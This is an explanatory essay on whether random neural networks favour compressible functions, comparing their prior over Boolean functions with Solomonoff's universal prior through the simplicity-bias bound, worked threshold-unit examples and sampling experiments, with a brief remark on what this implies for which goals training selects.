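# Do neural networks favour compressible functions? The evidence and what it implies for learned goals

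## What is a neural network's prior over functions, and why compare it with Solomonoff's?

An artificial neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its output for each input. The parameters are mostly connection strengths, called weights. Training usually adjusts them by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), a family of methods that repeatedly changes the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the error on a batch of examples. Before training, the programmer sets the parameters at random. The network already computes some function then, though not a useful one, and we can ask how likely the random setting was to produce that function.

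The odds are very uneven. Most functions almost never come up, and the ones that come up often tend to have short descriptions. This has invited a comparison with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method of prediction from 1964 that gives more weight to a hypothesis the shorter the computer program that produces it. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that researchers now regularly bring up the method as a possible part of the explanation for why deep learning works. Its success needs explaining because modern networks have more parameters than training examples and could fit those examples with an enormous number of functions, nearly all of them useless on new inputs. A built-in preference for simple functions could be what steers networks towards the useful ones.

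The comparison also matters for AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Different goals can produce the same behaviour during training but different behaviour afterwards, so the training data alone cannot determine which goal a system ends up with. Some arguments rely on the assumption that training favours the goal with the shortest description, and use Solomonoff's prior to model how likely each goal is. Research on random networks has studied input-output functions, which are not obviously the same thing as goals, so it is not clear how far the findings support these arguments.

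### From parameters to functions

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define the parameter-function map, which takes a setting θ of all the parameters to f_θ, the function that the network computes with that setting. "Function" here means only the complete table of inputs and outputs, so two networks with quite different weights and internal computations compute the same function if their tables match. Typically, a huge number of settings produce the same table.

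Now draw the parameters at random from some fixed distribution, say independent Gaussians. The prior over functions, P(f), is the probability that the network then computes f. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, write it as an integral:

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(θ) = f] p(θ) dθ

Here p(θ) is the density from which the parameters are drawn, and the bracketed term is 1 when the network N with parameters θ computes f and 0 otherwise. So P(f) is the share of parameter space that computes f, weighted by p(θ). It depends on the architecture and on p but not on any data, so it is a prior in the Bayesian sense, a probability assigned before seeing evidence.

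Researchers estimate P(f) by drawing a network's parameters many times and counting how often f appears. This works only if the same function turns up more than once, so much of the evidence comes from small networks with on/off inputs and a single on/off output. With n inputs, there are 2^n possible input combinations. Listing the output for each combination in numerical order turns the function into a string of 2^n bits. For n = 7, the standard test case, the string has 128 bits and there are 2^128 (about 3 × 10^38) possible functions. "Always output 0" becomes 128 zeros, and "copy the last input" becomes 010101… The order is a convention that affects the string but not the function, and Valle Pérez and colleagues report that it hardly affects the measured complexity as long as the ordering is itself simple.

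### Two inputs, worked through

The smallest nontrivial example is a threshold unit with two inputs and no bias term (no constant added to the sum). It outputs 1 if w1·x1 + w2·x2 is greater than 0, and 0 otherwise. We draw w1 and w2 independently from the same distribution, which is symmetric around zero.

For the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11, the sums are 0, w2, w1 and w1 + w2. The first output is therefore always 0, which rules out half of the 16 Boolean functions of two inputs. The other three outputs depend on the signs of the weights and, where the signs differ, on which weight is larger in absolute value.

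| Weights | Outputs for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Function | P(f) |
|---|---|---|---|
| both negative | 0000 | always 0 | 1/4 |
| both positive | 0111 | x1 or x2 | 1/4 |
| w1 positive, w2 negative, w1 larger in size | 0011 | copy x1 | 1/8 |
| w1 positive, w2 negative, w2 larger in size | 0010 | x1 and not x2 | 1/8 |
| w1 negative, w2 positive, w2 larger in size | 0101 | copy x2 | 1/8 |
| w1 negative, w2 positive, w1 larger in size | 0100 | x2 and not x1 | 1/8 |

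Each pattern of signs has probability 1/4. When the signs differ, either weight is equally likely to be larger in magnitude, so that pattern gives two functions with probability 1/8 each. If we plot (w1, w2) as a point in the plane, the six functions correspond to six wedges around the origin, two of them quarter-turns and four of them eighth-turns. If the weights are Gaussian, each function's probability is its wedge's fraction of a full turn.

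A theorem provides a check. Mingard, Skalse and colleagues (2019), in *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy*, proved that for a unit of this kind with n inputs, the number of inputs that it maps to 1 is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2^n − 1. In the table the counts 0, 1, 2 and 3 do each collect a total of 1/4. (Their theorem needs only the symmetry around zero. The separate eighths also need the two weights to be interchangeable.)

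Two functions that output 0 on the input 00 are still missing, because no weights can produce them. "x1 and x2" (the string 0001) would need two weights that are each zero or negative but add up to a positive number. XOR, or "exactly one of x1 and x2" (the string 0110), would need two positive weights whose sum is zero or negative.

An even split would give each of the 16 functions a probability of 1/16. The unit gives two of them 1/4 each and ten of them zero, so the map is strongly biased. It is less clear that the bias is towards *simplicity*, because "x1 or x2" is twice as probable as "copy x1", and it is hard to think of a natural description language in which "x1 or x2" is shorter. Four bits are too few for complexity to mean much. But the bias grows quickly with the number of inputs. With seven inputs, the theorem gives "always 0" a probability of 1/128, while an even split over all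 128-bit strings would give it 2^(-128).

The same example shows how a prior turns into predictions. Suppose one learns that the output for 10 is 1. That leaves 0111, 0011 and 0010, with prior probabilities 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The output for 11 is then 1 with probability 3/4. Someone who began with an even split over all 16 functions would still be at 1/2, and would stay there for every input not yet seen, whatever the evidence. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give the general version: under a uniform prior over functions, no learning algorithm beats guessing on the unseen inputs. A learner has to start out lopsided in some way. (That SGD picks functions in the proportions that this rescaling gives is a separate, empirical claim.)

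### Solomonoff's prior

The lopsidedness of Solomonoff's prior comes from program length. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) credits the idea to Solomonoff (1964), Kolmogorov (1965) and Chaitin (1966), who reached it independently while thinking about induction, information and randomness respectively. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x on a fixed universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program. A short program can output a million ones, but the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no program much shorter than a million bits.

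No valid program may be the beginning of another, so that the machine can tell where a program ends. If the machine's input comes from fair coin flips, a particular program of length l has probability 2^(-l). By Kraft's inequality, these probabilities never sum to more than 1 for any such set of programs, finite or infinite. For example, the codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 form such a set, and their probabilities sum to 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 1.

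Changing the machine changes K(x) by at most a constant, because a program for machine U also runs on machine V if one puts a fixed-length interpreter in front of it. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, state this invariance theorem as |K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ M, where M depends on the two machines but not on x. The constant is negligible for very long strings, but it can matter a great deal for a particular short string. Sterkenburg points out that if one fixes the string first and then chooses the machines, the difference can be any size. A 128-bit string is short in this sense, and strictly it has no machine-independent K.

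K also cannot be computed in general. No method can decide, for every program, whether it ever halts, so we cannot run all the shorter candidates and see which of them print x. Berry's paradox illustrates the problem. Bédard's version is "The smallest number that cannot be described by twenty syllables or less", which itself describes that number in nineteen syllables. Similarly, if a program could compute K, a short program could use it to find and print the first string of very high complexity. That string would then have a short program, which contradicts its high complexity.

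Now feed the universal machine coin flips and ask how probable each output is. The answer is the universal distribution, which *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) writes as

m(x) = the sum of 2^(-|p|) over all programs p that output x,

where |p| is the length of p. The coding theorem ties it to complexity from both sides:

2^(-K(x)) ≤ m(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x) + c), with c independent of x.

The lower bound holds because the shortest program for x is one term of the sum and contributes 2^(-K(x)) on its own. The upper bound, which Levin proved in 1974, is more surprising. It means that a string with no short program never has so many long ones that their contributions add up to something large. The proof uses a code. The values m(x) sum to at most 1, so by Kraft's inequality every x can be given a codeword of about −log2 m(x) bits, with no codeword the beginning of another. One fixed program decodes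 all the codewords, so a codeword plus the decoder is a program for x. K(x) is therefore at most −log2 m(x) plus a constant, and rearranging gives the bound. Since m is not computable, the code has to be built from estimates that approach m from below. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) does this by reserving codewords as the estimates improve, and the resulting codewords are at most four bits longer than −log2 m(x).

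Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit by conditioning a close relative of m, defined for infinite sequences, on the data so far. The bit that leaves the whole sequence more compressible tends to get the higher probability. The name "universal" refers to dominance, which means that for every computable distribution Q, m(x) is at least Q(x) times a factor that does not depend on x. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* puts that factor at roughly 2^(-K(Q)). Solomonoff's prior therefore gives some weight to any computable process that could be generating the data.

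### A complexity score one can compute

Experiments need a proxy K̃(x) for K(x), usually Lempel-Ziv (LZ) complexity, which counts the words that a 1976 compression algorithm cuts a string into. Each word starts at the first unread bit and grows one bit at a time until it no longer matches anything that starts earlier in the string (the earlier copy may overlap with the word itself). *On the non-randomness of maximum Lempel Ziv complexity sequences of finite size* (2013) splits 010011101101100 into the six words 0, 1, 00, 11, 101 and 101100.

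Dingle and colleagues turn the word count N_w into a score for a string of length n:

C_LZ(x) = log2(n) × [N_w(x) + N_w(x reversed)] / 2,

except that a string of only zeros or only ones scores log2(n). For 128 bits log2(n) is 7.

- The constant string scores 7. Without the exception it would have two words and score 14. The exception is there because one needs only the length to describe such a string, and the length takes about log2(n) bits.
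- The alternating string 0101… splits into 0, then 1, then everything else, since the remaining 126 bits repeat what came before and never produce anything new. The last word counts even so, a convention one can find in *On the Distribution Function of the Complexity of Finite Sequences*. Backwards it also has three words, and the score is 7 × 3 = 21.
- A random string has no single value, but the first 128 binary digits of π after the point can stand in for one. Forwards they split into 21 words and backwards into 22, for a score of 150.5. Strings of real coin flips should land in the same region, give or take a few words.

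These scores are not literal program lengths in bits. The last one is higher than the 128 bits it would take to write the string out. A short program can generate the digits of π, so a long enough run of them has a K far below its LZ score. The order of the inputs also affects the score slightly. "Copy the last input" and "copy the first input" both score 21, while copying any of the five inputs in between scores 28, although the seven functions differ only in which input they read. The score still clearly separates obvious regularity from apparent randomness, which is mostly what the experiments need.

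### What the comparison would require

Valle Pérez and colleagues suggested that networks may "intrinsically approximate universal induction", because the prior P(f) approximates the universal distribution, but they presented this as a possibility that still needed theoretical work. In its strongest form, the suggestion would mean that P(f) obeys the coding theorem with f in place of x, so that P(f) is bounded above and below by constant multiples of 2^(-K(f)).

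The upper half limits how probable a complex function can be. The rate at which probability falls with complexity matters because, as Mingard and colleagues stress, the number of strings with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If P(f) falls as 2^(-K(f)), the two cancel, and a random network is about as likely to compute a function at one level of complexity as at another. If P(f) falls noticeably more slowly, nearly every draw can be complex even though each simple function is vastly more probable than each complex one, because there are so many more complex functions. Dingle and colleagues derived a weakened form of this upper half for a broad class of ordinary computable maps, with constants that depend on the map.

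They did not prove the lower bound, and they say that simple outputs may have low probability too. For Solomonoff's prior the lower bound is the easy one, because a universal machine runs every program, including the shortest program for x. A network of fixed shape has no such guarantee. The two-input unit, for example, never computes XOR. The same failure occurs with parity, the generalisation of XOR to n inputs, which outputs 1 if an odd number of inputs are on. Parity's program stays very short however large n gets, yet a single threshold unit gives it probability zero for every n from 2 upwards, so the small size of the four-bit example does not explain the failure. Larger networks can compute parity, but that does not mean they are likely to do so at random.

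The lower half also matters for what the comparison can tell us. Sterkenburg attributes the reliability of Solomonoff's predictor to dominance, the weight it reserves for every computable process, and doubts that the preference for simplicity adds anything. If he is right, a network prior with only the upper half would share the feature of Solomonoff's prior that resembles Occam's razor but lack the dominance that the proof of reliability depends on.

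## How is the simplicity-bias bound derived, and what does it not prove?

The proof behind the upper half is short, and nothing in it is specific to neural networks. Dingle and colleagues adapted it from a standard procedure in algorithmic information theory, the field that studies Kolmogorov complexity. Take any map f that a computer can evaluate and that always finishes, with inputs of n bits. Pick one of the 2^n inputs at random, all equally likely, and let P(x) be the probability that the output is x. (In this section f is the map and x is an output. For a network, the inputs of the map are parameter settings, and x is the string that lists the outputs of the resulting function. Gaussian weights fit in too, since a computer makes them out of uniformly random bits.)

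### From a table of probabilities to a bound

Given f and n, a program of fixed length can apply f to all 2^n inputs and count how often each output occurs, producing a complete table of outputs and their probabilities. This might take impractically long, but K measures only the length of a program, not its running time. The program stays short even if most outputs in the table are complex, because a whole set can be much easier to describe than a typical member of it.

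The next step turns the table into a code. The Shannon-Fano-Elias method divides the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per output, each as long as that output's probability. The codeword for x is the midpoint of its segment, written in binary and cut off after 1 − log2 P(x) bits (rounded up). In the two-input threshold unit, "always 0" has probability 1/4, so its segment runs from 0 to 1/4. The midpoint is 1/8, or 0.001 in binary, so the codeword is 001. The string 0111 comes next and gets 011, and the four functions with probability 1/8 get 1001, 1011, 1101 and 1111. No codeword is the beginning of another, and more probable outputs have shorter codewords.

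Anyone who has f, n and the codeword can rebuild the table and look up x. The codeword plus a fixed amount of program is therefore a description of x:

K(x|f,n) ≤ −log2 P(x) + O(1).

Here K(x|f,n) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when f and n come for free, and O(1) stands for an amount that does not depend on x. Rearranging gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x|f,n) + O(1)).

The bound is a theorem that holds for every computable map, but "simple" here means simple *given the map* f. A string that otherwise looks like noise counts as simple if it has a short description given f.

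To remove f, Dingle and colleagues use two standard inequalities. Free access to f and n cannot make x harder to describe, apart from a constant, so K(x|f,n) ≤ K(x) + O(1). In the other direction, one can describe x from scratch by describing f and n first, so K(x) ≤ K(x|f,n) + K(f) + K(n) + O(1). Putting the second inequality into the bound gives

P(x) ≤ 2^(-K(x) + K(f) + K(n) + O(1)).

If f and n take far fewer bits to describe than x does, the extra terms are a small part of the exponent, and the upper bound on P(x) is roughly 2^(-K(x)). But even a 20-bit description of f raises the bound by a factor of about a million. One can safely neglect this factor only in the limit of very complex outputs.

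### Where proof gives way to assumption

Nobody can compute K(x), and nobody knows the size of the O(1) term. So the formula that researchers actually plot against data is a different one:

P(x) ≲ 2^(-aK̃(x)-b).

Dingle and colleagues call this their central ansatz, meaning a form they assume and then judge by how well it works. It replaces K with a proxy and the unknown terms with two constants. The ansatz needs the constant a because the proxy has its own scale, whereas K has a coefficient of 1 in the theorem.

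One can estimate a without fitting it to measured probabilities. If the map has N_O different outputs, their average probability is 1/N_O, and the authors expect the ceiling to come down to about that value at the most complex output. With b = 0 this means 2^(-a·max K̃) ≈ 1/N_O, and therefore

a ≈ log2(N_O) / max K̃(x).

For example, if all 2^40 strings of 40 bits can occur, the numerator is 40, and dividing it by a highest LZ score of about 67 gives a ≈ 0.60. The default guess for b is 0, but a modest sample of outputs usually gives a better value. You can guess which of two outputs is more likely without knowing a or b.

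The authors expect the formula to work for maps that meet five conditions:

- The map is simple, in the sense that K(f) + K(n) is much smaller than K(x) for large x.
- There are many more inputs than outputs, so that probabilities have room to differ.
- There are many outputs. In very small systems the pattern is hard to see.
- The map is nonlinear, because a linear map sends equally many inputs to every output that it can reach.
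- The map is "well behaved", which means that it does not produce a large fraction of pseudorandom outputs. A map that often produced strings like the digits of π would seem to prefer complexity.

The bound can omit f because the map is simple, and it can use K̃ in place of K because the map is well behaved. The proof does not use the other three conditions, which concern whether the map will show any bias.

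### Tests outside neural networks

Dingle and colleagues tested the formula on several systems that don't involve learning. One was the folding of RNA, a chain molecule made of four kinds of nucleotide. They drew 20,000 random chains of 55 nucleotides, computed which nucleotides bond to which, and wrote each bonding pattern as a bit string. Another was a model of the daily biological clock with nine differential equations and 15 parameters. Its output records whether a concentration is rising or falling at each of 50 moments. They also tested a financial model, in which a price fluctuates around its average and the output records which side of a threshold the price is on at each of 40 steps, and L-systems, which are symbol-rewriting rules that draw branching plants.

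| Map | a | b | Share of outputs that receives half of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA folding | 0.32 | 3.2 | under 0.1% |
| Circadian equations | 0.31 | 1.0 | 2% |
| Trading model | 0.60 | −4.38 | 0.6% |
| L-systems | 0.13 | 2.41 | 3% |

In all four cases the most probable outputs were simple, and the upper edge of the data roughly followed the predicted line. The slopes in the table come from the formula for a, while the values of b come from the data. With a slope of 0.32, ten more points of LZ complexity lower the upper bound on probability by a factor of about nine. For L-systems the factor is only about 2.5. The trading model's negative b raises its bound to about 21 times the default.

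The upper bound can even serve as a rough estimate of the probability. In *Multiclass classification utilising an estimated algorithmic probability prior*, Dingle, Batlle and Owhadi (2022) used 2^(-K̃(x)) to predict how often random RNA chains of 100 nucleotides fold into each of 17 coarse shapes. The predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the true frequencies.

Later tests had more mixed results. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, found no simplicity bias in a toy model of proteins, where a chain of 25 units of two types folds on a square grid. The probabilities in this model vary only by a factor of ten to a hundred, so the map has little bias of any kind. They also suspect that the chains may be too short, or that LZ complexity may miss the relevant patterns. A much more intricate model of how seals'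 teeth develop did show simplicity bias, whether they measured complexity by counting cusps or by counting patches of the tooth surface that face the same way.

The 2025 paper also tests a version of the bound for single mutations, which uses the complexity of the new output relative to the old one. The predicted slope was often wrong. In the circadian model, among cases where the upper edge was straight enough to have a slope, the prediction matched in 14% if every parameter setting counts equally and in 63% if every starting output does. According to the paper, nobody fully understands which systems will show simplicity bias. This makes the formula hard to refute, because one can blame any failure afterwards on the proxy, the size of the system or the lack of bias.

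### A biased map that does not favour simple outputs

If the map is not simple, as the first condition requires, it can be biased without favouring simple outputs. Dingle and colleagues filled a 32 × 32 matrix with random entries of +1 and −1, multiplied it by a string of 32 random bits, and replaced each of the 32 results with 1 if it was zero or more and with 0 if it was negative. The resulting map is strongly biased, with more than half of the inputs mapping to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but the probability of an output has no correlation with its complexity.

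If a row of the matrix has 20 entries of +1 and 12 of −1, its output bit is 1 for about 94% of random inputs. If a row has mostly −1s, its output bit is more often 0. The most likely outputs therefore tend to resemble the pattern of signs of the row sums, which is random when the matrix is random.

This does not contradict the theorem. The common outputs have short descriptions given M, so their K(x|f,n) is low. But M takes 32 × 32 = 1,024 bits to write down, while no output needs much more than 32, so K(f) is much larger than K(x) and the step that removes f fails.

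The example resembles a layer of a neural network, but it doesn't rule out simplicity bias in networks, because its random weights are part of the map and the data are the input. In the parameter-function map, the weights are the random input, and the map consists only of the architecture and the rules for evaluating it. This map can therefore have a short description even if the network has a billion weights.

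Dingle and colleagues then made the matrix simpler by degrees. In a circulant matrix each row repeats the row above, shifted by one place, so the first row and the shifting rule determine everything. They generated 25,000 of these at size 20 × 20 and found simplicity bias only when the first row was itself very simple. (For the simple 32 × 32 circulant matrix that they plotted, the formula for a did not work well, possibly because a large share of the inputs gave all zeros, and they fitted the slope instead.)

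How simple a map must be to show simplicity bias is still an open question. Dingle and colleagues (2025) returned to random matrices, this time with 15 × 15 entries of −1, 0 or 1, and again found no simplicity bias. Yet these maps are far from arbitrary, since each is specified by only 225 matrix entries, while a completely random assignment of 2^15 inputs to 2^15 outputs would take about 490,000 bits to write down. Flipping one input bit still leads somewhat more often to outputs that are simple relative to the starting one, so some structure survives.

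### A uniform map also satisfies the bound

If all N_O outputs are equally likely, each has probability 1/N_O, which is the lowest value that the predicted line reaches. Every output then lies on or below the line, so the bound holds even without any bias.

Dingle, Alaskandarani and colleagues (2024) discuss real cases of this in *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems*. One is the doubling map: take a number between 0 and 1, double it, drop the whole-number part, and repeat. Writing down a 1 whenever the number is at least one half and a 0 otherwise gives the binary digits of the starting number, so a random start makes every string equally likely. Yet the map seems to meet all five conditions, since it is very simple and nonlinear, and infinitely many starting points share the same first 25 digits. Dingle and colleagues argue that it lacks strong bias because it preserves the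 information in its random inputs, and strong bias requires much of that information to be lost on the way to the output.

The logistic map, which replaces x with μx(1 − x), shows that simplicity bias depends on the choice of inputs as well as the rule. The authors sampled a million pairs of μ and starting value, and recorded 25 bits for each. They found clear simplicity bias with μ anywhere between 0 and 4, where the upper edge of the data had a slope equivalent to a ≈ 0.6, compared with the a = 1 predicted using their rescaled proxy. With μ between 3.57 and 4, where many of the trajectories are chaotic, the slope was equivalent to a ≈ 0.1, and with μ fixed at 4 it was roughly zero.

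The theorem rules out very probable outputs that have no short description given the map. It does not show that very probable outputs exist. For neural networks, only measurements or a separate proof can establish that.

### Simple outputs that almost never occur

Many simple outputs are rare even in maps with a strong bias towards simplicity. Alaskandarani and Dingle (2022), in *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications*, report such outputs in essentially every map known to show simplicity bias. Poor complexity scores do not explain them, because a proxy that failed to detect a pattern would score a simple output as complex, which would tend to place it above the bound rather than below it.

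The reasons some simple outputs are rare are usually specific to the map. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* (Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis, 2020) gives several examples. A finite state transducer reads its input one symbol at a time, writes an output symbol each time, and has a fixed number of internal states. It rarely produces fifteen 0s followed by fifteen 1s because it has too little memory to count to fifteen. Among RNA chains of 15 nucleotides, two symmetric shapes have the same complexity score, but one is about 560 times as probable as the other because the rare one depends on isolated single bonds that are physically hard to form.

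They also found one in a threshold unit with seven inputs and a constant term. One function outputs 1 only for 1000000 and 0100000, and another outputs 1 only for 1000000 and 0111111. The two have similar complexity scores, but the second is much less probable. The input 0111111 shares "on" bits with most other inputs, so its weighted sum tends to rise and fall with theirs, and the unit seldom gives it a different output from the majority.

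The same paper proves a partial substitute for the missing lower half. One can describe an input p by first describing the output x that it leads to, and then giving p's position in the list of all inputs that lead to x. That list has 2^n · P(x) entries, so the position takes about n + log2 P(x) bits. This means that K(p|f,n) ≤ K(x|f,n) + n + log2 P(x) + O(1), or, rearranged,

P(x) ≥ 2^(-K(x|f,n) − [n − K(p|f,n)] + O(1)).

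The term in square brackets is the number of bits by which p can be compressed. If an output lies Δ bits below the ceiling, every input that produces it must be compressible by about Δ bits. In the RNA example, the inputs that produce the rare shape had a complexity of at most 8.6 on the paper's scale, compared with 21.4 for the common shape. Only about one input in 2^Δ can be compressed by Δ bits, so the combined probability of all outputs at least Δ bits below the ceiling is at most about 2^(-Δ+1), again up to the unknown constant. For Δ = 10, that is 1 in 512.

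So a random draw will usually land near the ceiling, but this does not by itself show a bias toward simple outputs. Draws from the doubling map also land near the ceiling, and nearly all of them are complex strings with probability 1/N_O, which is the ceiling for complex strings. The result also concerns the rare outputs taken together, so it does not guarantee any particular simple output a minimum probability, whereas Solomonoff's prior does.

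Alaskandarani and Dingle measured how much predictive power is left. They took 10,000 pairs of outputs and guessed that the simpler one in each pair was more probable, guessing at random when the two were equally simple. For the transducer, they were right for 79% of pairs when random inputs had generated the outputs, and for 63% when they sampled uniformly from the list of possible outputs. For RNA, the figures were 78% and 71%, though the second is probably too high because the sample of RNA shapes left out many rare ones.

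They also point out that simplicity bias can explain why networks generalise only if the simple functions that networks favour are the same ones that occur in nature. Under the full coding theorem, every simple function is probable, so the two sets would match automatically. The bound only puts an upper limit on each function's probability, so a network could favour one set of simple functions while a different set occurs in nature.

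### The unknown constant at 128 bits

The standard network experiments use 128-bit functions, which need programs of at most about 128 bits plus a small overhead. The proof can therefore limit P(x) in terms of K(x) only if the description of the map is much shorter than that. The description would have to specify the architecture, the arithmetic, how the weights are drawn and the order of the inputs, which is unlikely to fit into 50 characters of an ordinary programming language. Even 50 characters take 400 bits, which would put the ceiling for the most complex functions at about 2^(400 − 128) = 2^272. Since probabilities never exceed 1, the bound would exclude nothing.

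One could choose a universal machine with a network evaluator built in, which gives the map a very short description. This choice is legitimate because K depends on the machine only up to a constant. But a function would then count as simple if it is easy to specify given a network evaluator, and saying that networks prefer such functions would be close to circular. This amounts to using the bound with K(x|f,n), which the random matrix also satisfies.

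The bound is more informative for functions with more inputs. A function of 20 inputs is a string of about a million bits, while the program that evaluates the network hardly gets any longer. An overhead of a few thousand bits is then small compared with the complexity of a typical function, so the theorem implies that nearly all functions have minuscule probabilities. Simple counting also implies this, since at most 2^k functions can have a probability of 2^(-k) or more, but the theorem adds that the exceptions must have short descriptions. The theorem still cannot rank functions whose programs are shorter than the overhead. If the overhead is 2,000 bits, the upper bound on probability is above 1 both for a function with a 50-bit program and for one with a 1,500-bit program.

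The researchers who derived the bound acknowledge this gap. In 2018 Dingle and colleagues conjectured that results for very large x still hold approximately far outside the range where they can be proven, but found much less clear simplicity bias in RNA chains of around ten nucleotides. Their 2020 paper leaves open whether one can prove when the O(1) terms are unimportant. In their RNA classification paper, they write that these terms "could in principle dominate" and that it is not entirely clear to them why ignoring the terms works, though they add that much of computer science and physics also applies asymptotic results to finite cases. In their 2024 paper on dynamical systems, they say they do not think they have proven that the patterns they observed come from algorithmic information theory. At 128 bits, the case for the formula therefore rests on its record on other maps and whatever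 direct sampling of networks shows.

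## What do random networks compute, and how compressible is it?

Valle Pérez and colleagues studied a network with seven on/off inputs, one on/off output, and two hidden layers of 40 units each between them. The hidden units were ReLUs, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. They checked that this network, which has about 2,000 parameters, can compute almost all of the 2^128 functions of seven inputs. They then drew all the parameters at random, ten billion times for one distribution and ten million times for several others, and counted how often each function came up.

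Many functions recurred in ten billion draws, and their frequencies spanned as many orders of magnitude as the sample size allowed. If all functions were equally likely, the chance of seeing any function twice would have been less than one in 10^18. Among 10^8 draws, all the high-frequency functions had low LZ complexity, as the simplicity-bias bound predicts for a biased map.

These results did not depend much on the distribution of the parameters. Gaussian and uniform distributions with several variances gave nearly the same curve of frequency against rank, though more drastic changes of scale can matter for other kinds of unit. In samples of a million draws each, going from no hidden layers to two produced more complex functions, most likely because the network could then compute more functions. Increasing the depth further, to five and then eight layers, shifted the draws back towards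 simpler functions.

In all plots of this kind, any function that appears in a sample of N draws has an estimated probability of at least 1/N. A function that comes up once in 10^8 draws gets an estimate of 10^(-8), even if its true probability is 10^(-20). The plot therefore leaves out functions that came up only once. This avoids overstating the probability of complex functions, but it also means that the plot cannot show simple functions that are rare.

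### Eight orders of magnitude measured, 39 claimed

Valle Pérez and colleagues estimated that P(f) varies over 39 orders of magnitude, far more than any sample could show. They got this figure by ranking the functions from most to least frequent and fitting Zipf's law, under which probability is inversely proportional to rank:

P(r) = 1 / (ln(N_O) × r).

Here r is the rank and N_O = 2^128 is the number of possible functions. Since ln(2^128) = 128 × 0.693 = 88.7, the law gives the following values:

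| Rank | Probability under Zipf's law | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10^(-2) | within the sample |
| 10^8 | 1.1 × 10^(-10) | about the limit of ten billion draws |
| 2^128 ≈ 3.4 × 10^38 | 3.3 × 10^(-41) | extrapolated |

The first and last probabilities differ by a factor of 3.4 × 10^38, which gives the 39 orders of magnitude. The draws cover about eight of them, and the other 30 or so depend on the assumption that the line stays straight.

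Some evidence supports the extrapolation. The formula fits the measured part with no adjustable constants. Mingard and colleagues also tried the same kind of extrapolation in 2019 on a single threshold unit with seven inputs and a constant term, where the number of computable functions is known to be about 8.4 billion. They fitted a line to 10^8 draws, extended it until the probabilities added up to 1, and got 7.6 billion, or 91% of the true number. But the fitted slope was −0.85 instead of −1, and a slope of −0.84 with the same intercept would cut the estimate to roughly a third. With five inputs, where they could find every function, the probabilities departed from the line at the highest ranks. The seven-input test also extended the line by only a few orders of magnitude, not 30.

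Still, simple counting guarantees most of the 39 orders of magnitude. The 2^128 functions have an average probability of 2^(-128), so the rarest has at most that probability. Mingard and colleagues proved that a ReLU network without constant terms computes "always 0" with probability at least 2^(-7). For such a network, the most and least probable functions therefore differ in probability by a factor of at least 2^121, which is more than 36 orders of magnitude. How the probability falls between these extremes remains unmeasured.

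How compressible a typical draw is depends on how probability falls with rank. Under Zipf's law, the functions up to rank R make up about log2(R)/128 of all draws. The number of bits needed to state the rank of a randomly drawn function would then be spread evenly between 0 and 128. Someone who already had the ranking could therefore identify an average draw with about 64 bits, half the length of its table. A probability of 2^(-K(f)) would produce the same even spread.

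The measured ranks cover only about the first 27 of those 128 bits, or a fifth of the draws. The plot of frequency against LZ complexity used 10^8 draws but omits every function that came up only once. The law implies that such functions accounted for about five draws in six, so the plot is good evidence only about the most probable functions.

### Functions that are mostly 0 or mostly 1

The simplicity-bias bound cannot show that a network is biased, so the bias has to be proved separately. For the threshold unit without a constant term, it follows from Mingard and colleagues' theorem that every possible number of 1s in the output table is equally likely.

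In their argument, they draw the sizes of the weights first and then the signs. The n sizes have 2^n subsets, and each subset has a sum. The number of inputs for which the unit outputs 1 equals the number of these sums that are smaller than the sum of the positive weights. With sizes 3 and 1, for example, the subset sums are 0, 1, 3 and 4. If only the weight of size 3 is positive, two sums are below 3, and the unit outputs 1 for two inputs (10 and 11). With probability 1, each choice of signs gives a different sum of positive weights and so a different count. All 2^n choices of signs are equally likely, so the counts are too.

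This favours functions whose outputs are nearly all the same, because there are fewer of them to share each count's probability. With five inputs, "always 0" is the only function with no 1s and gets the full 1/32. The unit can compute 370 functions with sixteen 1s, and these also share 1/32, or 1/11,840 each on average. Mingard and colleagues describe this as a bias towards low entropy, where the entropy of a function is

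H = −p log2 p − (1 − p) log2(1 − p),

and p is the fraction of inputs that it maps to 1. H is 0 for a constant function and 1 for a function that outputs 1 half the time.

Low entropy alone does not make functions very compressible. A hypothetical random network might be able to compute every function of seven inputs, with every count of 1s equally likely and no preference among functions with the same count. One could describe the function it computes with about 7 bits for the count and, on average, about 88 more to identify the function among those with that count. The total of 95 bits is only about a quarter less than the 128 bits of the full truth table. If random networks produce much simpler functions than this, they must also favour simple functions among those with equal counts.

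The threshold unit shows some bias of this second kind. Among the functions of seven inputs with exactly 64 ones, which all have the maximum entropy, the seven most frequent are those that copy a single input. For five inputs and uniform weights, Mingard and colleagues calculate that "copy the last input" has a probability of 1/3,840, about three times the average for its count. With Gaussian weights, it is about ten times the average. So this bias, unlike the result about counts, depends on the shape of the weight distribution. In the uniform case, it is also smaller than the bias towards constant functions, since "always 0" is 120 times as probable as "copy the last input".

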